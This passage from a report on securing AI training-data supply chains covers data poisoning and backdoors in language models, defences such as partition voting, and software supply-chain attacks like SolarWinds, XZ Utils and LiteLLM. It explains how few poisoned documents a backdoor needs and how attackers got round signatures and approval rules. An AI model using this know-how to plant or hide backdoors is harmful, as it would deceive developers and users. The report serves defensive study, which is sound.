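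The advantage of sharing a supplier is that four customers are more likely than one to notice a problem, and the supplier can then warn the rest.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppliers do not fail independently if they run the same software or buy from the same agency. WordPress, for example, runs most of the pages with comment sections that Graf and colleagues found. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders entered many organisations through one company's software update, and the thieves who stole Mercor's data also used compromised shared software.

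If a shared flaw has a chance q of exposing every supplier at once, and r is the risk from their separate failures, the total is

R = q + (1 − q) × r

Suppose q is 1 per cent and there are a hundred suppliers. The total risk from a fixed-count attack rises only from 63 to 64 per cent, while the risk from a share-dependent attack rises from practically zero to 1 per cent. Almost all of that 1 per cent comes from the shared flaw, so buying from another hundred publishers with the same software would not reduce it.

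Common causes can also make a long list of suppliers look better. If each supplier's 1 per cent chance of failure comes entirely from software they all share, they all fail together or not at all, so the risk is 1 per cent for either attack, whether there are five suppliers or a hundred. The 63 per cent figure applies only if a hundred suppliers fail independently. Independence therefore increases the developer's risk from a fixed-count attack, even though it is the whole reason for using many suppliers against a share-dependent attack.

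Syndication has similar effects. If sixty newspapers print the same agency's report, they are one supplier for that report. Removing duplicates would correct for this, except where reporters had rewritten the agency's version. A developer counting its suppliers should therefore count the organisations that write and edit the text, then check which systems they share.

### Scraping depends on one archive

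Much of the open web reaches developers through a single organisation, Common Crawl, though it may look like the extreme case of many suppliers. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97 per cent of the documents available for Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and all of two other public collections, DCLM and FineWeb. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues count 9.67 billion documents from Common Crawl out of 9.97 billion. By length, Common Crawl's share of that pool is 87 per cent. Its share of the final training mix is 76 per cent, or nearly 79 per cent counting a set of mathematics pages that another team selected from the same archive.

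OpenAI and Anthropic use Common Crawl alongside their own crawlers. The Allen Institute uses it too, as does, indirectly, everyone who trains on FineWeb or DCLM. Few licensed suppliers can have as many customers.

A scraped corpus therefore combines the weaknesses of many suppliers with those of one. Anyone with a web page can attempt a fixed-count attack, just as any supplier on a very long list could. An intruder or a dishonest employee at Common Crawl could in principle also attempt a share-dependent attack, by altering pages from thousands of honest websites after the crawler has collected them. The websites' own security would not prevent this.

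Scraped data may pass through further intermediaries. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used 104 Common Crawl collections, the latest from December 2024. Where the DCLM project had already extracted the text of the pages, they used its version. Someone who altered DCLM's files could therefore have changed Olmo 3's training data without touching the websites or Common Crawl.

Common Crawl has a defence that private archives lack, because many people have downloaded it. If someone changed an old collection, the new files would no longer match the copies that universities and companies already hold, and anyone could compare them. This protects old collections much better than the newest one, which nobody has copied yet.

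### Learning from sources that may be hostile

The calculations above all assume that the developer combines all the data into one corpus, so one bad supplier can affect the whole model. In theory, a learner that keeps its sources separate can do better.

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, studied learning from several sources that each provide the same number of labelled examples, such as pictures with the correct names attached. An adversary can rewrite everything from a fraction of the sources. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which means that a learner given enough examples will probably get as close as one likes to the lowest possible error. No learner can do this if an adversary can corrupt a fixed fraction of a single dataset, however much data there is. Konstantinov and colleagues proved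 that a learner can do it when the data comes from separate sources and fewer than half of them are hostile.

For each pair of sources, their method finds the candidate rule whose error rates on the two datasets differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between the sources. It keeps any source that is close to at least half of the others and trains on all the kept sources together. A hostile source can still be kept if its data closely resembles an honest source's, but then it does little harm.

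A second theorem shows that if a learner first merges all its sources, as developers generally do, an adversary can keep the learner's error above a fixed level however much data each source provides. If a fraction α of the sources is hostile, that level is α/(8(1 − α)), or about 3 per cent when one source in five is hostile, even where a perfect rule exists. The theorem guarantees only that the error exceeds this level with a probability of more than one in twenty, but collecting more examples does not remove that risk.

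With k honest sources, the error that remains under the better method shrinks roughly in line with

1/√(km) + α/√m

Leaving out constants, five sources of 10,000 examples each, one of them hostile, give 0.007. A hundred sources sharing the same 50,000 examples, twenty of them hostile, give 0.014, so a few large sources are better when the proportion of hostile sources is the same. If only one of the hundred is hostile, the result is 0.005, slightly better than with five sources. A single clean source of 10,000 examples gives 0.010, so pooling data can be worthwhile even when one source is hostile. Under a third theorem, if the hostile fraction stays the same, adding sources alone cannot bring the error down to the minimum, and each source has to supply more examples.

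These theorems do not yet apply to pretraining. They assume that all honest sources draw their examples from the same distribution, but a newspaper and a code archive have little in common, so the comparison might reject an honest but specialized source. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier proof that when honest sources cover different inputs, a learner can find a reliable rule for each source but not one reliable rule for all. The theorems also do not account for computing time, and nobody can search every setting of a model with billions of parameters for the largest difference between two archives.

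The theorems also don't rule out backdoors, because they limit only a model's average error. A trigger that never appears in honest text doesn't affect that average, so a model could reach the lowest possible error and still contain a backdoor. A source with 250 poisoned documents among millions of good ones would look almost identical to a clean one. The theory is therefore more relevant to attacks that depend on the share of data that is poisoned.

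Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied a problem closer to language modelling. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which words people mean by a certain typing error. Each user supplies a batch of k samples, too few to learn from alone, and a fraction ε of the users may be malicious. The best achievable error is proportional to ε/√k, even with an unlimited number of users. A false pattern is easier to recognise in a bigger batch, so raising the batch from one sample to a hundred reduces the malicious users' influence tenfold. As in the work by Konstantinov and colleagues, more text from each source reduces an error that remains however many sources are added.

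The proof holds only if fewer than one source in 900 is hostile, so one bad supplier among a hundred is too many. Honest sources also have to be nearly alike. If they may differ from the true distribution by η, an error of at least 2η can remain, which would be large for publishers with different subjects and styles. The number of sources has to be on the order of (n + k)/ε², where n is the number of possible words. For 50,000 words and one hostile source in a thousand, that is about 50 billion sources.

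Later work removed some of these obstacles. The running time of Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm grows exponentially with the number of words. In *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), Chen, Li and Moitra found much faster algorithms, which also need far less data for many common kinds of distribution. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) allows honest users to differ slightly, as they do in crowdsourcing. But the algorithms in all three papers estimate one list of probabilities, whereas a language model has to estimate a new list after every possible sequence of words.

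### Letting separate models vote

Another defence works even when honest sources differ from one another. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split a training set into parts, trained a separate image classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. A hash of each picture determines its part, so adding one poisoned picture can change only one vote. If 700 of 1,000 classifiers answer "cat" and 200 answer "dog", an attacker who adds 249 pictures cannot change the result, whatever the pictures contain.

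This guarantee covers fixed-count attacks, but accuracy falls because each classifier learns from a small part of the data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. The number was nine on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, and 20 on German traffic signs. There may be little room for improvement. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproven conjecture is right, voting of this type comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual models learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

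A developer could give each supplier its own part instead of using a hash. Corrupting a supplier would then win the attacker one vote, however many documents that supplier delivered. If five models agree, an attacker has to corrupt three suppliers to change the result. If each supplier has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted, the chance of that is about one in 100,000. If a hundred models agree, the attacker has to corrupt around fifty suppliers. With voting, more suppliers are therefore safer even against a fixed-count attack, whereas with a merged corpus they are less safe. But the developer would have to train a hundred models on a hundredth of the text each, and every one would be far worse than a single model trained on all of it.

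The original guarantee also fails for text. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, note that a language model chooses each token based on the previous ones. A guarantee for the tenth token assumes that the first nine are fixed, so it no longer holds if an attacker changes the third. There are also far too many possible answers to treat each as a category.

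Ghitu and Wicker distinguish between stability, which means that an attacker cannot change the text at all, and validity, which means that an attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful text. Suppose that ten models vote on the next word, with six for "water", three for "soap" and one for "ammonia". An attacker can make "soap" win by corrupting two models, but has to corrupt three to make "ammonia" win. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates the second number, which is often more useful because a harmless change of wording does not matter much.

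Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on fine-tuning. For agents that call software tools, they could guarantee validity when an attacker altered up to 0.5 per cent of the training examples. Against ordinary backdoor attacks, voting reduced the success rate from 40–48 per cent to under 6 per cent. However, every model has to run for every answer, and they describe the resulting delay as an unsolved problem. Training only part of each model shortens the delay but weakens the guarantee.

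Fine-tuning is a sensible place to start, because Souly and colleagues name infiltrated contractors as a possible route for poison and its datasets are small enough to train on several times. A developer with five contractor firms could fine-tune five copies of a model, each on one firm's work. But all five would start from the same pretrained model, and if that model already had a backdoor, they could all give the same backdoored output in the vote.

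## What attacks on software suppliers teach about data suppliers

Software companies have dealt with corrupted suppliers longer than AI developers have, and they publish more about what went wrong. Most programs include parts that other people wrote. Customers install updates to those parts with little checking, much as an AI developer might accept new articles from a licensed feed.

### Four attacks

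In 2020, intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The intruders, whom the American government identified as Russian intelligence, then broke into roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. Their malware sat on the server that assembled the program, swapped in an altered file during assembly and put the original back afterwards, so the code that SolarWinds' programmers worked on stayed unchanged. SolarWinds then signed and shipped the result. Nobody noticed for more than eight months, and the customers at risk were those who had followed the usual advice to keep their software up to date. An altered text archive would likewise reach every developer that licensed it, although no text supplier has anything like 18,000 AI customers.

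XZ Utils, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux, depended for years on one unpaid volunteer. In late 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending in useful fixes, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to share the work. Jia Tan gradually gained the right to publish releases, and in February 2024 published one containing a hidden way into some Linux machines. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it about five weeks later because logins were taking half a second too long. Jia Tan got in by earning trust rather than stealing a password, and a patient freelancer or forum moderator could do the same. Such a person might well have scored highly on Wikimedia Enterprise's credibility signals, which include an editor's experience.

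LiteLLM, an open-source tool that lets programs use AI models from many companies, suffered two attacks in 2026. On 24 March, attackers put two malicious versions on PyPI, the public library where Python programmers download packages. Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Security Townhall Updates* that LiteLLM's automated tests ran a security scanner called Trivy and always fetched its latest version. Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM kept its publishing passwords where the scanner could read them. PyPI (2026) also traces the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

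The malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes. The security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 automated build systems. According to SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026), CloudSEK described these figures as reconstructed exposure that needs independent verification. Intruders did reach the data vendor Mercor through LiteLLM.

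AI developers also run other people's tools on their data. Extraction software, language filters and AI-text detectors process every document in a corpus, whether licensed or scraped. Someone who compromised one of these tools could add or remove text even if every data supplier had done its job properly.

### A valid signature on a malicious release

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March. Dholakia's *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* lists the changes, including digital signatures on its Docker images (ready-to-run copies of the program). A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a particular file, and that anyone can check. LiteLLM added the signatures so users could confirm an image came from LiteLLM.

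On 21 October, LiteLLM's official release system published a malicious version with a valid signature. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when the company accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. Staff quickly noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub account and gave access to everything in it. The attacker also used it to collect two engineers' tokens.

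The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a different repository. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the requirement. Normally one engineer had to start a release, and an account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve it. Earlier that week, to speed up bug fixes, LiteLLM had started letting any second engineer approve it instead. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

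LiteLLM (2026) confirms that its own system "built, signed and published" the malicious version. The signature proved that LiteLLM's release system had signed those exact files and that nobody had changed them since, but not that the files came from code LiteLLM's programmers had reviewed or that anyone at the company meant to publish them. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, points out that the package's recorded origin also looked correct. But the release system had taken its code from "Berri-AI", a repository whose name differed from the official one by a hyphen.

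Dholakia and Jaff had said signatures were meant to guard against stolen publishing passwords, altered files and version labels moved after release. In March, signing would have helped users who checked signatures, but in October the attacker controlled the genuine release system. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so intruders have no signing key to steal. An attacker who took control of the release system could still get a valid signature.

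| | Way in | Valid signature? | Time before disclosure or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Server that assembled the program | Yes | Over eight months |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A trusted volunteer | Yes | About five weeks |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A security scanner | Signing came later | About 40 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | A key that nobody cancelled | Yes | Under two hours on PyPI |

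Outsiders raised the alarm in at least three of these cases. FireEye, a security company and SolarWinds customer, discovered that attack while investigating a break-in of its own, and Freund had no part in running XZ Utils. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) credits the security company Upwind with the first report of the October attack. They could investigate because they had access to the software. A licensed archive goes to a few developers under confidential contracts, which leaves far fewer people who could notice a problem with it.

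### Hashes and signatures for text

A hash protects a file from the moment someone records the hash. Software users can specify an exact version by its hash, and Cornelißen recommends this because it prevents a new release from being installed automatically on the day it comes out. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the March attack did not affect users of its official Docker image because the image used fixed versions of its components.

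An AI developer could keep a hash of every article in an archive and compare it with the same article in the next delivery. Many recent stories would differ because newspapers correct them, but articles more than a year old should seldom change, and a person could probably review those that did. This would catch an intruder who added a trigger phrase to a few hundred old stories. It would miss text that was false from the start, such as the invented essays at Business Insider, which would have matched their hashes for the four months they were online.

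A signature can show who approved the text, but its value depends on when they sign. If a publisher's export system automatically signs everything it sends, an intruder who changes an article in the publishing system will get a valid signature, as LiteLLM's attacker did. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), the joint guidance that BABL AI summarised, recommends the better practice of signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the change.

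At a newspaper, the editor who approved a story could sign it with a key kept on a separate device. The developer would reject any later version that lacked an editor's signature. This would keep out the false articles that the Ghostwriter intruders put on news sites, unless they had also taken over the editor's device. It would not keep out the Margaux Blanchard essays, because editors had approved them. The NSA guidance similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

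### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program and their versions. A 2021 American executive order, issued after the SolarWinds attack, called for companies selling software to the government to provide one. The list helps customers quickly check whether a product contains a compromised package. But it may leave out tools that the supplier used but did not ship, such as the compromised scanner in the March attack on LiteLLM.

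A bill of materials for training data could record the supplier, delivery date and version of each batch, and which models trained on it. SPDX, a common format for software bills of materials, has had a section for datasets since 2024. To be useful for security, the record would also have to include the suppliers' suppliers, and it should list the filters and other tools that processed the text. When the made-up summer reading list appeared, a developer with such a record could have searched for everything that came from King Features instead of checking each newspaper. The developer could also have found every paper from a Hindawi special issue after the journal retracted one of them.

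An ingredient list saves time once somebody has found a problem, but it does not reveal whether an ingredient is bad. It is most valuable before training, when the developer can still remove the batch. Developers can easily list the web addresses and crawl dates of scraped data, but a page's address does not identify the people who commented on it.

### Access, warnings and waiting

LiteLLM required two engineers to take part in each release, but one attacker with two stolen tokens could satisfy that rule. Approval from a physical device is harder to fake, though Jensen and Wang concede that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove that requirement too. An approval rule is therefore only as secure as the account that can change it.

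Text suppliers could require a second person, using a separate device, to approve changes to old articles. They could also limit how much one account may publish or change. A limit would have hindered the Hindawi guest editor who handled hundreds of the retracted papers, probably without inconveniencing honest editors much. Neither measure would stop someone like Jia Tan from publishing a moderate amount of text over several years.

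Once a supplier knows about a break-in, it can warn its customers, but its first account may be wrong. On the day of the October attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had taken tokens from the logs of an internal system. Two days later it traced the attack to the uncancelled key instead and revealed that the attacker had had access since 10 October. Customers would still have known from the start which release to remove. The same kind of mistake is worse with an archive, because a warning about one day's articles could leave out eleven days of other changes. A developer should set aside everything delivered since the last date the supplier is sure its system was clean.

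Waiting before using new material can protect people even when nobody has warned them of an attack. Cornelißen notes that anyone who leaves a new release alone for a few days would have avoided the October attack entirely. With software, however, waiting also delays security fixes. Park reports that LiteLLM was already sending its business customers a fix for a flaw due to become public on 27 October.

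Delaying the use of training text does much less harm. A model can learn as much from last month's newspaper as from today's, and developers that need current news can get it by retrieval. A month's delay would have kept out the Polish Press Agency's false mobilisation notice and most Wikipedia vandalism, but not the fake Hindawi papers, which the journals took far longer to retract.

### A second source

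A developer can check an article against a second copy of it or against another account of the same event, and the two checks catch different problems. Comparing a licensed feed with the newspaper's public web page would reveal a sentence that someone had added to only one, so scraping is useful even to a developer that trains only on licensed text. The comparison fails if both copies come from the same altered database, but a crawl made before the alteration would still show the difference.

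Developers can help test a newspaper's claim by comparing it with other papers' reports. If only one of five papers reports that a chemical plant released chlorine, the developer has a reason to look again. This comparison works badly for the exclusive stories that make a newspaper worth licensing, and the other reports may all come from one news agency. It also doesn't help detect a trigger, because reporters choose their own words, so a strange phrase in only one report is no evidence of tampering.

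The NSA guidance recommends a version of this for scraped data. For example, an image and its caption would be trusted only if they appear together on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many sites. The Pravda network has many sites and could easily pass such a test. A rule strict enough to exclude it would also discard an enormous amount of legitimate text that appears in only one place.

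### Why bad text is harder to deal with than bad code

Researchers quickly worked out that LiteLLM's malicious October release included three files that did not belong there, which collected passwords and sent them to a web address registered eight days earlier. Malicious code usually has to do something unusual, which a researcher can observe by running it on an isolated computer. By contrast, a false sentence about a medicine in training data looks like a true one, and it has no effect until a model has trained on it.

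The closest a developer can come to running suspicious text is to train a small model on it and test that model. Like other tests, this will probably miss a backdoor. It might also pass a batch that would do serious damage in a full-scale model, because Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked much less often in their smallest model than in their largest.

Finding a backdoor would not show where it came from either. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a research programme run by IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research funder, describes how models can develop "natural Trojans" from accidental patterns in their data, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these weaknesses even though nobody planted them. Odd behaviour in a model is therefore weaker evidence of an attack than password-stealing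 code in a LiteLLM package, because the behaviour may only reflect odd data.

The remedies also differ. LiteLLM told its users to go back to version 1.106.2 and replace every password the malicious code could have reached, which was a lot of work but had a clear end. Reese and colleagues describe completely removing a backdoor without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods they tested can weaken a backdoor, but the defender cannot be sure that none of it remains, so retraining is still the surest remedy.

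Poisoning text has disadvantages for the attacker too. One bad file is enough to compromise a computer, while even a simple pretraining backdoor took about 250 documents, and each one is another chance for someone to notice. Poisoning also takes longer to produce results than a software attack. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that in October the LiteLLM attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud within four and a half hours. Someone who poisons an archive may wait months for a developer to train and release a model, without knowing whether the text got through the filters.

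Criminals who want quick money have little reason to poison training data rather than steal. Jensen and Wang found that the attacker in LiteLLM's internal systems had looked mainly for keys to paid AI services. A government that wanted to change models' answers about a war could wait longer for results. The many attacks on software suppliers are poor evidence that attacks on training data are equally common, but they are better evidence of how intruders would get in.

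### What governments ask for

The NSA guidance, issued in May 2025 with partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives different advice for three types of web data. For curated collections such as LAION's and crowd-edited sites such as Wikipedia, it largely adopts Carlini and colleagues' proposals. It adds that the compilers of a collection should check the originals periodically and certify that the collection was clean at publication, and that developers should use only snapshots that a trusted party has verified.

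The advice on crawled pages is much stricter. The agencies say that an organisation without the resources to check these pages should not use them until some system for establishing trust exists. The guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, and this advice is reasonable for a hospital training a small model. It does not help a leading laboratory much, since the laboratory can always say that it has the resources. The agencies also admit that they cannot yet prescribe precise methods for filtering data at this scale.

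If there are only a few poisoned examples, the guidance recommends adding more clean data to outnumber them so that the model "forgets" them. This may work against attacks that depend on the share of training data that is poisoned, but results that Souly and colleagues published five months later suggest that it does little against simple backdoors.

The agencies also say that developers should "strongly consider" requiring data suppliers to certify that their systems are free from known compromised data. Such a certificate would not cover compromises the supplier had failed to detect. On 20 October, LiteLLM could truthfully have certified that it knew of no problem with its releases, although an attacker had controlled its GitHub account for ten days. A certificate would be more useful if it described how the supplier had checked.

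China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, requires developers to sample a source before collecting from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes forbidden political material, they must not use the source. They must check again after collection. A national standard based on these rules took effect in November 2025.

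The limit keeps out sources full of banned content, but it is far too loose to prevent poisoning. A source with a million documents could contain 50,000 bad ones and still pass. The rules also call for a manual check of at least 4,000 items from the whole training set. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents are hidden in a pool of 9.7 billion, the size of Olmo 3's after the removal of duplicates. The chance that the sample includes even one of them is about

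4,000 × 250 / 9,700,000,000 ≈ 0.0001

or one in 10,000. The inspector would then have to recognise it, although a poisoned document need not contain anything illegal.

Other parts of the Chinese rules are more useful for security. They require developers to use several sources for each language and each type of data. This makes it harder for one corrupt supplier to provide most of the text on a subject, but it also gives attackers more places to insert a backdoor. Developers may use purchased data only if the seller provides assurances about its origin, quality and security, with supporting documents that the developer must review. This is stricter than the NSA's advice to consider asking for a certificate. For contracted data, nobody may both label and review examples in the same task, and a reviewer must approve every label that concerns safety. That would make it harder for one dishonest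 worker to insert a bad example, but two working together could still do it.

European law relies more on disclosure. In its template for public summaries, the European Commission asks developers to list the top 10 per cent of the domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken, with a shorter list for small companies. Attackers could in principle use such a list to choose targets, but the summaries have so far been of little use to them because no provider in the AI Accountability Lab's review had named the websites it crawled.

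Even a complete list of a model's training sources would probably not help attackers much. They can already search Common Crawl and guess that developers train on Wikipedia. Someone planting a simple backdoor can use almost any site that accepts comments. The list might be more useful to someone targeting the training data in a less widely used language, where it could reveal that a few little-known and badly protected sites provide much of the text.

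On the template, developers state whether they have signed commercial licences for data, but they don't have to name the sellers. An attacker looking for a publisher to break into would learn more from Press Gazette's list of deals. Leaving the sellers' names out of the summary therefore hides little about the famous ones, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see how many developers depend on the same obscure archive.

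A list of domains would also help defenders. If researchers discovered that intruders had altered a news site in March, they could warn every developer that listed the site. They could also watch for listed domains that had expired or changed hands. Some details are better kept private, especially the times of future crawls, which would help an attacker decide when to plant a false page.

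## What is lost when scraped text is left out

A developer that trained only on licensed and contracted text would be safe from attackers who can only plant text through web pages or comment boxes. It would also pay far more for much less text, covering fewer subjects and languages. No leading developer is known to have tried this, so the evidence comes from smaller models and calculations.

### How much text is for sale

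The legal scholar Matthew Sag argues that licensing will never supply enough text for a leading language model. Sag and a colleague, Peter Yu, worked out that The New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 3. The implied rate is

15,000,000,000,000 / 316,000 ≈ 47 million tokens a year

or roughly a hundred articles of 1,000 words a day, which is believable for a newspaper of that size.

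The comparison covers only what one newspaper will write from now on. The Times has been publishing since 1851, and 175 years at the current rate would come to about 8 billion tokens. That is one part in 1,800 of Llama 3's training text, but other newspapers have archives too, as do book publishers, journals and platforms such as Reddit. Developers can also train on the same text several times, or use models to generate more. So the calculation shows only that no single publisher could replace the web, and few people claim that one could.

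Sag's stronger argument is that only a few companies hold clear rights to large collections, and nobody actively manages the rights to most of what people have written. One document adds almost no value to a model, so negotiating over it costs more than it brings in. Sharing out the money from a collective licence would also be hard. ASCAP, an American society that collects fees for songwriters, has data on which songs get played, but nobody can reliably tell which documents shaped a model's answer.

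The Dutch model GPT-NL gives a better idea of what an organised effort can collect. The research institute TNO leads the project and aims to use only lawfully obtained text. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), by van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, lists 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other training corpus contains, along with 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish. The total is about 3.5 per cent of the size of Llama 3's training data. Some of the text comes from permissively licensed pages in Common Crawl.

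According to TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025), publishers representing most of the Dutch press agreed to supply articles from more than 30 newspapers, and TNO expected this to double the amount of high-quality Dutch text. If the starting amount was about 36 billion tokens, the added text would be about a quarter of 1 per cent the size of Llama 3's training text.

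Text whose copyright has expired is free, but it is old, and it is scarce in many languages. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. A model trained only on that corpus would lack information about later discoveries such as penicillin.

The supply of text on the web is also finite. Quartz reports a projection by the research group Epoch AI, made with 80 per cent confidence, that developers will use up the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. This gives developers good reason to buy archives as well, but not to stop scraping.

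### Models trained on openly licensed text

An open licence lets anyone reuse a text without asking or paying. It differs from a contract with a supplier, but models trained on openly licensed text are the best test so far of training without most of the web.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) gathered 7.6 terabytes of openly licensed and out-of-copyright text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and Wikipedia. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens. The team excluded sources when it was not confident that the copyright holder had granted the licence, because people often repost others' work under licences they have no right to give.

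The team trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on the team's own data averaged 40.8 per cent over seven tests, compared with 36.2 to 37.6 for models trained on earlier openly licensed collections and 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages. It did as well as the FineWeb model on exam questions but much worse on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, where it scored 39.9 per cent against 48.2.

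Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model called Comma, with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. It averaged 54.7 per cent over 11 tests, ahead of the 53.4 for Meta's first LLaMA model, which was the same size and was trained on about the same amount of unlicensed text. This lead comes entirely from two programming tests. On the other nine, Comma averaged 58.9 and LLaMA 59.9.

Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3. Kandpal and colleagues say that no reliable comparison is possible with a model that had 36 times as much training. That is fair for judging the quality of each token. But a developer deciding whether to give up the web also has to consider quantity, and 36 trillion tokens of openly licensed text are not available.

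The team was already short of text at 1 trillion tokens and had to train six times on many of the sources. For a second version with 2 trillion, which averaged 57.4, it used some sources up to 16 times. This repetition weakens security. Three of the sources repeated six times were Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites, Wikimedia's wikis and GitHub discussions. Together they supplied 28 per cent of the training mix, and almost anyone can write on them. If each repeat counts as much as a new document, which is uncertain, an attacker who needs 250 exposures would have to get only 42 posts into one of these sources, or 16 if the developer used it 16 times.

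A later comparison is less favorable to Comma's data. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each of nine corpora, with the same settings throughout. The second column of the table leaves out two tests on which, according to the researchers, models score much better if their training data included text written as instructions.

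| Corpus | Average over 11 tests | Average over nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (scraped pages chosen for educational value) | 57% | 64% |
| MixtureVitae (mostly permissive, with synthetic text) | 56% | 59% |
| Comma's training data | 50% | 56% |
| Common Corpus, English part | 47% | 53% |

MixtureVitae nearly matches FineWeb-Edu on the full set, but on the nine tests it is closer to Comma. Its advantage over other permissive collections comes partly from model-generated text. *MixtureVitae* (2025) explains that real examples of reasoning and conversation are scarce in strictly permissive sources, so its compilers generated synthetic ones with permissively licensed models. Kandpal and colleagues avoided synthetic text because its legal status is unsettled.

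Using synthetic text makes security depend on another supplier, the model that wrote it. Even if that model has a permissive licence, its developer may have trained it on scraped pages. Some of the web's false claims can then return through the synthetic text, much as Midjourney's pictures brought traces of scraped data into Adobe's licensed library.

*Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter successor to the Common Pile work, meant to be used alongside a stronger model to reduce copying. In the paper's comparison, it scores highest among openly trained models of its size, but below Comma and the models trained on unlicensed text. Wikimedia's sites made up 70 per cent of the final stage of its training, so an undetected bad edit there could have had an unusually large effect.

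### Leaving out sites that object

Other researchers have kept scraping but removed sites whose owners object. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what is lost by doing this. They started from FineWeb-Edu and deleted every site that had disallowed AI crawlers by January 2025, even if it had allowed them when it was crawled. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens.

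Researchers trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from a full corpus and the same number from a reduced one. General knowledge was unaffected, with average scores of 42.5 per cent for the full corpus and 42.8 for the reduced one. When they also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, the score was 42.6. Tests of political and time-sensitive facts showed no drop either, so news about world events was evidently available elsewhere.

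The losses were in narrower areas. Models trained on the reduced corpus were worse at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at rejecting claims that someone had altered to mislead a model. Fan and colleagues suggest that newspapers help models reject such claims. The models were also weaker in medicine. After 1.6 trillion tokens of training on the reduced corpus, the researchers trained for another 100 billion with or without the blocked medical sites. Including those sites raised the score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on a mixed set about public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. A model that started from a shorter training run gained almost nothing, so this result needs repeating.

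Fan and colleagues also measured how much of a site's text remains after the site is blocked. Before the deletion, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a long passage with an article from The New York Times, and afterwards 0.267 per cent still did. About three quarters of the overlap therefore remained, much of it on sites that had republished the articles. A developer that blocks a publisher to remove an altered story could likewise miss most of the copies.

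This study removed the big publishers from the training data and kept the rest of the web, which made up for most of the loss. A developer who gave up scraped text would do the opposite, keeping the big publishers and losing the rest of the web. The study provides little evidence about whether the publishers' text could make up for that loss.

The Swiss model Apertus was trained under the same rule on a large scale. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly all of them crawled. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller version scored 61.6 per cent, close to the 63.4 of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B but well below the 71.9 of Qwen2.5 7B. The larger one scored 65.2, compared with 75.9 for Llama 3.1 70B and 83.3 for Qwen2.5 72B.

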